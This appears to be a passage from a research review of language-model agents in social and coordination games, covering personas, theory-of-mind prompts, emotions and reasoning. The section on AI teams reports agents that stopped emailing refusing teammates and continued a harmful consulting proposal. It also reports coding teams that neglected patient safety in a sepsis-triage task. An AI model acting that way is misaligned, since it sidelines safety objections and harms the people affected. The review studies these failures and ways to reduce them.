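Sohail and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate how deeply each player was reasoning. They estimated that GPT-5 most often reasoned exactly one level above its opponent, for all three opponent levels. Among people, this pattern was clear only against level-0 opponents. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can infer how an opponent plays from a record of its moves, without being told to think about how the opponent plays.

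People and GPT-5 played under different conditions, which makes the comparison between them less fair. Each person faced all three programs in turn and had to notice when the opponent's behaviour changed, whereas each run of GPT-5 faced only one program. The researchers then combined three runs into one simulated participant. People also had only 3 seconds per move. The estimates of reasoning depth leave out the 45 per cent of rounds for which the fitted model gave no dominant belief. Players who reasoned at the right depth more often didn't score significantly higher within any group.

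*GENSTRAT* (2026) also suggests that models still differ in how well they use information about an opponent. Researchers told models the strategy of a programmed opponent, and only GPT-5.4 improved by a statistically significant amount. They didn't test whether models could discover the strategy through repeated play. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) separates using a known strategy from discovering one by describing the opponent's reasoning in one condition and showing only its past moves in the other. It covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller open models, with opponents up to level 9. A separate model reads each player's reasoning without seeing the player's move, so researchers can compare what the player writes about its opponent with what it does.

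In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker agents that could remember earlier hands built up predictions of their opponents and departed from standard play to exploit the weaknesses they found. Agents without memory formed no such predictions in any of ten runs. The design almost guaranteed this, since those agents had no record to learn from, but the result supports the suspicion that some theory-of-mind prompts work by drawing agents' attention to the record of earlier moves.

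All these games reward outwitting an opponent, so they can't show whether GPT-5 or GPT-5.4 would also predict the other player's move in order to cooperate. Kang's analysis gives no reason to expect this in a single-round dilemma. In repeated games, prediction could help both sides. For example, GPT-5 often cooperated with a tit-for-tat opponent until the last round in the experiment by Sakai and colleagues.

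### When the partner's goals are hidden

In most of these games, a player knows what the partner stands to gain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, studied negotiations in which each side's priorities were private. Agents from two unnamed model families negotiated 160 times over five issues. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue and needed only to notice it. They reached a deal 96 per cent of the time, but missed the shared interest in 77 per cent of those deals. A random choice among the packages acceptable to both sides would have done about as well.

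Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a single model to infer the partner's priorities. When the model read them in the role of one of the negotiators, it identified the partner's top priority 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess. In another test, the model read the same transcripts as an outsider with its own stake in such deals. Its accuracy was 67 per cent when its own priorities matched the partner's and 52 per cent when they were reversed. The evidence about the partner was identical in both cases, so the model was partly assuming that the partner shared its priorities. Rewriting the partner's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

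Li and colleagues also asked the model what the partner believed about the negotiator's priorities. Its answers matched the partner's stated belief 73 per cent of the time, although such beliefs were correct only 51 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they infer what the partner is thinking. But the same model gave both answers from the same transcript, so the answers may agree only because it interpreted the text the same way both times.

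In experiments that combine personas with predictions, a persona may change what an agent expects of others as well as what it wants. An agent told that it is selfish might predict selfishness and so trust its partner less, an effect of the persona that could be mistaken for theory of mind. Researchers could test this by giving agents with different personas the same record of a partner's moves and comparing their predictions. As a possible remedy, Li and colleagues suggest making the agent commit to a view of its partner before it sees its own payoffs.

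## Personas and perspective-taking in groups with a shared task

In many practical tasks for teams of agents, such as writing a program together, all agents share the same payoff, so a selfish agent has as much reason to cooperate as an altruistic one, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. The team can still fail if every agent makes the same move, or if each leaves a job to the others. A persona or a theory-of-mind instruction might therefore help by making agents act differently, whether or not it makes them kinder. Predicting what the others will do is also useful, as it was for GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes.

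### Ten agents and one hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

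Suppose the target is 55, as in an example on the project page for Riedl (2026). All ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, and the program reports "too low". Each agent raises its guess by 1, which would be a sensible correction if it were playing alone, but the sum rises to 60 and the program reports "too high". If all the agents then return to 5, they can alternate between 5 and 6 until the game ends. When ten agents all guess the same number, the sum is always a multiple of 10, so they can't reach 55.

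The group would win if five agents guessed 5 and five guessed 6, which could happen without any agent understanding the others. If all ten agents guessed 5 and each then tossed a coin to decide whether to move to 6, exactly five would move about 25 per cent of the time. This kind of randomness may be why groups in a preliminary experiment succeeded more often at higher sampling temperatures.

Riedl compared three conditions, with 200 groups in each. The plain prompt tells every agent to start with the midpoint of the remaining range, which encourages identical guesses. In the persona condition, each agent also gets one of 20 characters, such as Andrej, a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third condition adds a theory-of-mind instruction to the personas. Riedl summarises it as "think about what other agents might do", but the full text also tells agents to consider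 whether others are guessing higher or lower, and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". This nearly states the solution, so an agent that moves away from the midpoint may be following the instruction without having inferred anything about the others.

### Synergy and redundancy

To find out whether the agents worked as a group, Riedl used a method that divides information into types. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the guesses of two agents and $Y$ something we want to predict. The mutual information $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ measures how much knowing both guesses reduces our uncertainty about $Y$. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write it as a sum of four parts:

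$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}.$$

Redundancy (Red) is information that each guess provides on its own. Each of the two unique parts (Un) is information that only one of the guesses provides, and synergy (Syn) is information available only from both guesses together.

For example, suppose two agents need their guesses to add up to 11, and each guesses 5 or 6 at random. Knowing one guess doesn't help us predict whether they will succeed, since the other agent is equally likely to guess either number. If we know both guesses, we know the outcome, so all the information is synergy. Now suppose the second agent always copies the first. The sum is 10 or 12, and we can tell from either guess alone whether it is too low or too high, so all the information is redundancy. Agents that behave identically can therefore never produce synergy.

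But two agents can depend on each other synergistically without bringing the group any closer to its target. Riedl therefore also measured how well three agents' current guesses predicted the group's error in the next round, and interpreted a high value as a sign that the agents were aligned with a common goal.

### What changed and what didn't

Personas made agents differ more consistently from one another, either in how high they guessed throughout a game or in how quickly they changed their guesses. The added instruction increased these differences. With it, the guesses of three agents also predicted the group's error significantly better than in either of the other conditions. Riedl concludes that the instruction produced groups whose members had distinct roles and a shared goal.

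However, the groups' success rates were similar in all three conditions, with no significant differences. Riedl then tested for an indirect effect, in which the instruction increases synergy, which in turn increases success. The estimate was about 3 percentage points, with $p = 0.053$. Even if this effect is real, something else about the instruction may have offset it. In a separate regression, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but each was associated with more success when the other was high. This result is correlational because the experiment did not assign levels of synergy to groups.

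Whether the added instruction increases synergy also depends on how synergy is measured. On the project page, Riedl writes that synergy was significantly higher with the instruction. But in the paper's main test of synergy between pairs of agents, 18 per cent of groups with the instruction had a significant result, compared with 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt and 44 per cent of groups with personas alone. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two, he found pairwise synergy only in the groups with the instruction under one statistical correction, and only in the groups without it under another.

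The measure of goal alignment is also ambiguous. It was significant in about 16 per cent of groups of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 2 per cent of GPT-4.1 groups, although the Llama groups mostly failed. Riedl attributes the Llama result to oscillation, because a group that swings back and forth is easy to predict. A high value for GPT-4.1 therefore shows that the group was more predictable, but not necessarily that its members were coordinating.

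Riedl never tested the theory-of-mind instruction without personas, so it is unclear whether agents need both. The content of the personas seems to matter little, since neither the presence of particular characters nor the diversity of a group's characters had a detectable effect on success. Riedl suggests that personas work as markers that help agents differ from one another. If so, arbitrary labels might work as well as life stories, and testing them would be a useful control.

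### Other models and human players

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table shows the percentage of groups that found the target and the percentage whose agents differed significantly from one another.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the target** | | | | |
| Plain | 11 | 53 | 60 | 51 |
| Personas | 14 | 59 | 75 | 71 |
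| Personas and instruction | 5.5 | 61 | 71 | 58 |
| **Agents differed** | | | | |
| Plain | 86 | 68 | 64 | 89 |
| Personas | 92 | 77 | 77 | 94 |
| Personas and instruction | 80 | 86 | 86 | 97 |

Personas increased success in all four models, most clearly in Gemini and Qwen3. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction reduced success in three models and raised it by only 2 points in Llama 70B. These results support personas more than the instruction, although most of the differences are uncertain with about 100 groups per condition. Differences among agents weren't enough for a group to succeed, since agents differed in most Llama 8B groups and those groups rarely succeeded.

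Riedl reports that Llama 8B did significantly worse with the instruction than with the plain prompt ($p = 0.007$), but this p-value seems to belong to the comparison with personas alone. The percentages imply 200 groups per condition, which would give a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference from the plain prompt and 0.007 for the difference from personas alone. Either way, the instruction didn't help this model.

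Qwen3 often got stuck while reasoning. When the group's feedback contradicted an agent's own search, the agent kept reconsidering what the others might be doing and couldn't settle on a number. One agent reasoned that it should guess 9 if the others were at 8, but that it didn't know whether they were. Some loops had a simpler cause, such as an agent concluding that 8 was too low, 9 was too high and no whole number lay between them. Riedl got around this by telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. This instruction may itself have helped the groups, because an agent that keeps its number makes the sum easier for the others to correct.

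People playing this game often do that. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared four language models with human groups of 2 to 17 players. In the larger groups, 19 per cent of people kept the same number for a whole game when they could see the size of the group's error, but no agent ever did. With this more precise feedback, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of the error on average, while groups of agents overshot, correcting about 139 per cent.

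Maini and colleagues also told agents without personas to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group's behaviour, which comes closest to the condition missing from Riedl's experiment. The instruction didn't systematically help, and most models needed more rounds with it. But the groups had only two or three players, and the models didn't include GPT-4.1, so the instruction might still work without personas in Riedl's setting.

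Training had a clearer effect than instructions. Maini and colleagues rewarded a smaller Qwen model for keeping its previous guess, and saved versions of it during training. The model went from almost never keeping its guess to almost always keeping it. The versions in between often solved the most games, as the coin-toss example would suggest. A group needs some agents to change their guesses while others keep theirs, and this can happen without the agents modelling each other's minds.

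### Agreeableness in working teams

The guessing game has a clear solution, and its agents don't talk to each other. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested personas in teams that talk while they work. Three agents wrote software together, five developed research ideas, and two bargained over the price of a product. In most runs, every agent had the same level of agreeableness, a trait that strongly affects cooperation in two-player games.

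Keluskar and colleagues classified what the agents said as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgements. In GPT-4o coding teams, questions, disagreements and suggestions together made up 44 per cent of what agents said without a persona, 42 per cent with high agreeableness and 93 per cent with low agreeableness. Across all four models, low agreeableness brought this share to between 93 and 95 per cent, while high agreeableness changed it by at most 12 points.

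The table shows how many milestones the teams completed, as judged by a language model. "Neutral" means that the disagreeable agent was described more mildly, as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus.

| | Coding: no persona | Coding: low | Coding: neutral | Research: no persona | Research: low | Research: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
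| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

Low agreeableness lowered performance on research tasks in every model except Claude. On coding tasks, only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues argue that the strict rules of a programming language protect the code from the effects of a hostile conversation, but the evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek's coding score fell by 18 or 27 per cent, depending on which of two published baselines is correct, and the confidence interval for the effect includes serious harm.

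Part of the low-agreeableness persona's effect comes from its wording. The persona calls the agent "very uncooperative" and "very selfish", which is close to telling it to be a bad teammate. With a neutral description, GPT-4o regained most of the research score it had lost. Grok-3 and DeepSeek regained very little, so the harsh adjectives can't explain most of their decline.

High agreeableness raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 37 to 71 per cent for GPT-4o and from 31 to 60 per cent for Claude, but Keluskar and colleagues found no significant change in outcomes on team tasks. They suggest that it had little effect because developers already train models to be cooperative. This could explain the team tasks, but it doesn't fit the bargaining results, where the models clearly had room to become more accommodating. A more likely reason is that a buyer or seller gives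 up money by conceding, so willingness to concede affects whether they reach a deal, while agents writing a program together have nothing comparable to concede.

A single disagreeable agent might still be useful as a critic. In a small pilot, Keluskar and colleagues gave one agent low agreeableness and its teammates no persona. They conclude that the critic works best in the lead position, where a team can match or slightly exceed the baseline. GPT-4o research teams completed 9.7 milestones with the critic in the lead, compared with 4.2 and 7.6 in the other two positions. But DeepSeek research teams did better with the critic in second position than in the lead. No team with a critic scored higher than its model's baseline in the table above.

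### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

A team can also fail because nobody checks the finished product. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams met business goals better than single agents but followed their developer's ethical guidelines less closely. For instance, when some agents in a consulting team refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and continued the work.

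Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of this gap and ways to close it. They used five Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model. A manager divided a programming task into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. In one task, the team had to build a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The team was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

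Catching sepsis cases and staying within budget are conflicting goals. There were 28 patients with sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14 people, so a program that stays within budget can catch at most half the cases. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety as the share of sepsis cases caught, and used a single agent's choice between the two goals as their standard. Teams using the model Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent, while the gap with Sonnet 4.6 was only about 1 point.

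In a second task, teams built a news recommender that had to attract views without promoting misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models. An asterisk marks differences that weren't statistically significant.

| | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5* | 4.3 |
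| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5* |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. Having a safety lead helped greatly in the sepsis task on average, but not with Opus 4.1, and it made little difference in the news task. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document of safety requirements written by the manager.

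Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review each other's work, assigning a separate reviewer to each coder, and having the manager review everything, but none of these reliably closed the gap. Telling the reviewers to focus on safety didn't reliably help either, and neither did telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem they saw. That last instruction is very similar to the lead's, so the lead's success probably depended on being the only one to receive it.

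Srinivasan and colleagues explain this as diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents who would act when alone fail to act in a group. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm and whether any had tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task but only 16 per cent in the news task, so most of the gap in the news task needs another explanation. The experimenters didn't control these behaviours directly, and the model reading the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced what it recorded.

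A higher safety score also isn't necessarily better overall. For example, a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, but at four times the budget. The document in particular seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, since it barely changed how often they tested the program or noticed harm.

Srinivasan and colleagues didn't try a theory-of-mind instruction, such as asking each coder which checks the others are likely to skip. With that instruction, eight coders running on the same model might all give the same answer and then all do the same check, or all leave it to someone else, much like ten agents moving together from 5 to 6. Naming one coder to do the check avoids this because the coders no longer have to guess who will act.

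The same solution would work less well in a game with a temptation to defect. If one player in the four-person public goods game had to contribute all 10 of its points while the others gave nothing, it would end with 5 points and the others with 15. A selfish agent would have good reason to refuse that role. A coder who tests the program for the whole team gives up nothing to its teammates, so it only needs to know that testing is its job.

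## Asking agents how they feel before they punish

Psychologists often cite anger to explain why people pay to punish selfish strangers. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in language models, using 4,068 agents and 1,159 people. Agents punished more when they were first asked how they felt. This shows that the question changes what agents do, but not that feelings cause the change.

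### The punishment game

In the main study, each participant played 60 rounds as an observer. In each round, Player 1 split 30 points with Player 2, either equally or by keeping 16 to 20. The observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, between 0 and 9, to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero without changing Player 2's share. The players were new in every round, so the observer couldn't benefit later from punishing as a signal of trustworthiness.

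Punishment in this game doesn't make the outcome more equal. If Player 2 receives $s$ points, the gap between the players is $30-2s$ before punishment and $s$ after it. Punishing narrows the gap only if $s$ is below 10, but Player 2 always received at least 10. For example, after a 16:14 split, punishment turns a gap of 2 points into one of 14. An observer who cared only about equality between the two players would have no reason to punish.

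Participants rated their feelings on two scales after seeing the split and again after choosing. One scale ran from −100 (very unpleasant) to +100 (very pleasant), and the other from −100 (calm) to +100 (excited). People gave their ratings by clicking on a grid, and agents wrote two numbers.

Liu and colleagues created 1,017 agents on each of four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent's persona copied the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant, including scores for sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity. The researchers therefore told agents how strongly they react to unfairness before asking them how they felt.

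### Unfairness and cost

All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-V3, the paper reports a ratio of 8.4, but it also reports a regression coefficient of 18.33, which implies a ratio in the tens of millions. A coefficient that large usually means the language model made the same choice almost every time.

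People punished more as the split became less equal, and less as the cost rose. Among agents, punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then hardly changed up to 20:10. Agents also responded less to cost than people did, though the two reasoning models responded more to it than the other two. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

An agent that punishes every unfair split gives up 225 of its 600 points over the game. People responded to how many points they would lose by punishing, even though all 600 were worth only about 6 yuan. So the fact that points are worth nothing to a language model might not fully explain its indifference to losing them.

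In *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this game on ten models, including several newer ones. The table shows how often each model punished and its score on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. The last column shows how varied the model's emotion ratings were, where 0 means they always fell in the same narrow range.

| | Exam score (%) | Rounds punished (%) | Variety of ratings |
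|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 35 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 12 | 83 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 79 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22 | 71 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 15 | 58 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 49 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 44 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 33 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 20 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 13 | 0.56 |

Models therefore no longer generally punish more than people. GPT-5 punished about as often as people did, and Gemini 3 Pro much less often. Qwen3 Instruct punished at almost exactly the rate of an agent that punishes every unfair split and no equal one, which would be 50 of the 60 rounds, or 83 per cent.

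Lei and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability enforce fairness rigidly and that stronger reasoning makes them more lenient, but the evidence is thin. They report a rank correlation of −0.56 between exam score and punishment, which with only ten models gives a p-value of about 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the text questions may also be a copying error, because it matches GPT-5's to four digits and is about twice Claude's score on the full exam. Using Claude's full-exam score instead weakens the correlation to about −0.28. The developer could matter as much as ability, since the four most punitive models are the four from DeepSeek and Qwen.

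But models from the same developer can also differ greatly. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Qwen2.5 model rarely punished in a similar game, while DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits almost regardless of what it cost them. The prompt may have encouraged punishment, because its sample answer, given to show agents the required format, included the choice to punish.

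### What asking changed

All the agents in these comparisons rated their feelings, so the results can't show how the question itself affects punishment. Liu and colleagues therefore ran their four models again without the question. The table shows how much the question increased punishment. Its effect on humans was 0.67 on a logarithmic scale, and the first column gives the difference $d$ between its effect on each model and its effect on humans. The question therefore multiplied a model's odds of punishing by $e^{0.67+d}$. The third column applies this to an agent that would otherwise punish 30 per cent of the time. The last column comes from the main study and shows how closely punishment followed the pleasantness ratings after unfair splits, with cost held constant. An asterisk marks a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

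| | Difference from people | Odds multiplied by | 30% would become | Correlation with pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 2.0 | 46% | −0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.05* | 2.1 | 47% | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.03 | 5.5 | 70% | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.71 | 11 | 82% | −0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.46 | 169 | 99% | −0.10 |

The last column runs in the opposite direction to the others. Ratings and punishment were most closely correlated in o3-mini, where asking for ratings changed punishment least, and least closely correlated in GPT-3.5, where asking changed it most. With four models this could be chance, but it shows that a strong correlation is a poor guide to how much asking affects punishment. Because o3-mini is a reasoning model, it may judge the split before it answers, whether or not the prompt mentions feelings, and its rating may then reflect that judgement. GPT-3.5 reported more negative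 feelings than people did, even after equal splits, so its ratings barely distinguished fair from unfair treatment. The question or its own negative rating may have made it more punitive in general.

The comparison with people is less reliable because they played a different version of the game. The 76 people made five choices without rating their feelings, then ten with ratings, then five more without. They punished more once the ratings began, and the increase partly persisted after the ratings stopped. But in their version Player 2 received only 10 to 23 per cent of the money, compared with 33 to 50 per cent in the agents' game. Punishment in the human version also narrowed the gap between the players, which gave people an extra reason to punish.

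Liu and colleagues also had another 66 people solve simple sums instead of answering the emotion question, marking their answers on an identical grid. Their rate of punishment didn't change significantly, so an extra task before the choice is probably not enough to make people punish more. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of 0.0004, but this overstates the certainty because it treats 1,420 choices as independent when only 142 people made them.

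The main text reports no results from this control for the models, although it matters more for them. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 don't reason at length before answering, so writing anything about the split might change their choice. A mathematics question would test that. A further control could have agents rate how fair the split was, on the same −100 to +100 scale. If that increased punishment as much as the emotion question, the cause would be attention to unfairness, not emotion in particular.

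### Telling an agent that it is angry

Asking an agent how it feels leaves the emotion up to the model. Many other experiments specify the emotion in the prompt, which is closer to assigning a persona. An agent told that it is angry is given a role to play, so its behavior shows what the model associates with angry people.

In *EAI* (2024), Mozikov, Severin and colleagues gave agents one of five emotions before a game: anger, sadness, happiness, disgust or fear. Some prompts only named the emotion, while others blamed it on the other player or on an outside event. In the ultimatum game, anger made responders accept fewer offers in all 11 models tested in English, as it does in people. As proposers, nine of the 11 models offered less when angry, whereas people in the comparison studies offered more. These results give only the direction of each change, so some changes may be very small.

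In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, assigning agents anger or fear led to more defection, particularly in larger models, and assigning them happiness led to more cooperation. The prompts in the repeated games also asked agents about their emotions each round, so the effect of being assigned an emotion is mixed with the effect of reporting one. Comparing agents that are only assigned an emotion with agents that are only asked about their emotions would separate the two effects.

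A prompt can also induce an emotion without naming it. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, a 2026 paper on a one-player gambling task, the model first writes about 100 words describing a scene that would make it very angry, without using the word "angry". Using this method in a punishment game would reduce the chance that the agent is simply obeying an instruction to be angry.

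Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered the model's activations rather than changing the prompt. Ong and colleagues used the same method for personality traits. Lin, Du and colleagues tested small models in seven kinds of games and measured how far decisions moved, as a share of the possible range, and how far they moved in the direction expected from research on people.

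Steering models towards emotions changed many of their decisions, but so did steering them in a random direction. With chain of thought, Qwen2.5 3B's decisions moved by an average of 0.297 under emotional steering and 0.305 under random steering. Movement in the direction seen in humans was 0.021 for emotions and −0.004 for random steering, so most of the change was general disruption. Lin and colleagues argue that reasoning amplifies the effect of emotion, because decisions moved further with chain of thought in 18 of 23 models. For Qwen2.5 3B, however, chain of thought increased the effect of random steering just as much, from 0.211 to 0.305. The clearest human-like effects were among responders in the ultimatum game, which fits the results for angry prompts.

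It may also matter who sees the emotion. The ratings in *Outraged AI* were private, but Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Philippsen and colleagues in which people punished less in a prisoner's dilemma when they communicated their emotions, but not when they expressed them privately. *B3Emo* (Stepin, Mozikov and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden, visible and deliberately manipulative emotions in ten models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, emotionally attuned models cooperated with people about twice as much as standard models cooperated with one another. This comparison changes both the partner and the model's use of emotion, so it can't show how much each contributed.

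### An emotion question among other components

Cross and colleagues also asked agents about their feelings, but the question added little in the trust experiment and didn't bring agents' behaviour closer to people's in the public goods game. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that asking increases punishment, because the two studies measured different behaviour. Liu and colleagues counted how often agents chose to punish someone immediately after being asked about that person's unfairness. Cross and colleagues mainly measured how much money agents sent, returned or contributed.

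In the public goods game, an agent that is angry with a free-rider can't fine that player, though it might vote to exclude them. Without a count of those votes, we can't tell whether the emotion question made agents more punitive while hardly affecting contributions.

The emotion question may also have had less to add in Cross and colleagues' study, where the agents already had a persona and a theory-of-mind question. Liu and colleagues added it to agents that had a persona but no separate question about the other players. An agent that has already written that a player is selfish may gain little from also writing that it is angry about it.

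The difference could also come from the model, since Cross and colleagues used GPT-4o, which Liu and colleagues didn't test. Running GPT-4o in Liu and colleagues' game with neither question, with each alone, and with both would show whether the theory-of-mind question or the emotion question makes the other redundant.

### Reports and inner states

Liu and colleagues argue that an intermediate emotional state may guide the models' decisions. They also claim that their experiment rules out training data as the sole source of the link between emotion and punishment, but this doesn't follow. Training data contains many descriptions of people who get angry and then retaliate. A model that learned this pattern could continue it by punishing after it writes a strongly negative rating. If the prompt didn't ask for a rating, the model would have none to continue from.

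They also found that pleasantness ratings contributed more than any other factor to predicting the two reasoning models' choices, with a share of 43 per cent for o3-mini and 41 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 21 per cent for people. They interpret this as a sign that models give emotion more weight than people do. But a single assessment of the split could produce both the rating and the choice. The rating would then predict the choice well without causing it, which would fit the small effect of asking o3-mini how it felt.

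GPT-5 punished about as often as people, although its ratings were the least varied of the ten models, so human-like punishment doesn't require human-like reports. Lin and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they steered the Qwen2.5 models towards an emotion, one layer at a time, and had them name their current state. Even at the most effective steering strength, anger became the preferred answer in only 29 of 88 layers, and fear in 7. An internal change that researchers label as fear therefore often doesn't appear in the model's reports.

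Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the models' internal processes. A simpler experiment could test whether the content of an agent's report affects its decision. After the agent rates an unfair split, the program could replace that rating with one from an equal split before asking for a decision. If the agent then punished less, the written number would be influencing its choice. If it punished just as often, the effect of asking would more likely come from the question itself or from a judgement the model had already made.

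## Instructions to reason about payoffs or about everyone's behaviour

Some prompts only make the agent reason before it acts, without mentioning feelings or other players' minds. In a public goods game, GPT-4o contributed much less often when it had to reason step by step. In a simulated fishery, most models kept the fish stock alive longer when their context included one sentence about what would happen if everyone caught too much. Both prompts draw attention to consequences, so their opposite effects need an explanation.

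### Step-by-step reasoning and reflection

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a four-player public goods game in which each player contributed all or none of its 100 points and the pot was doubled. The table shows what a player earns.

| | Other three contribute | Other three keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 200 | 50 |
| **Keep** | 250 | 100 |

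Without reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, contributions fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 per cent of trials. In another condition, the model saw its own first answer followed by the instruction "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut contributions by 57.7 per cent, to about 41 per cent of trials.

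The payoffs may explain this. In each column, keeping the points earns 50 more than contributing them, so an agent that compares its own two options will keep them. An agent that compares everyone contributing (200) with everyone keeping (100) would favour contributing. Li and Shirado describe one five-step chain in which GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared the two, and finally considered uncertainty and its own interest. The strategy question that Cross and colleagues used in their public goods game included an instruction to be selfish, but this prompt did not, so GPT-4o supplied that goal itself.

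GPT-4o's contribution rate started at 96 per cent, so it could hardly rise, and any text that made the model choose at random would have lowered it to about half. Random choice alone can't explain a rate of 33 per cent, but 41 per cent isn't clearly below half. Being told to answer again may also have suggested to the model that its first answer was wrong. To check this, researchers could show the model a first answer of "keep" and then give it the same instruction. If it often switched to contributing, the request to reconsider would explain part of the effect.

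### Models with built-in reasoning

Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six games, with 100 trials of each. In the table, each arrow goes from the result without reasoning to the result with it. The dictator column shows how many of 100 points the model gave away, and the ultimatum column shows the lowest offer out of 100 that it would accept. The other columns show the percentage of trials in which the model cooperated or punished.

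| | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
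| Qwen3 30B | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in all 15 comparisons, but by very different amounts. Claude and Qwen3 provide the cleanest evidence because the experimenters could switch reasoning on or off in the same model, whereas the models in the other pairs may also differ in their training. Even for these two, the effect varied widely, with reasoning lowering cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 4 percentage points for Claude and 100 for Qwen3.

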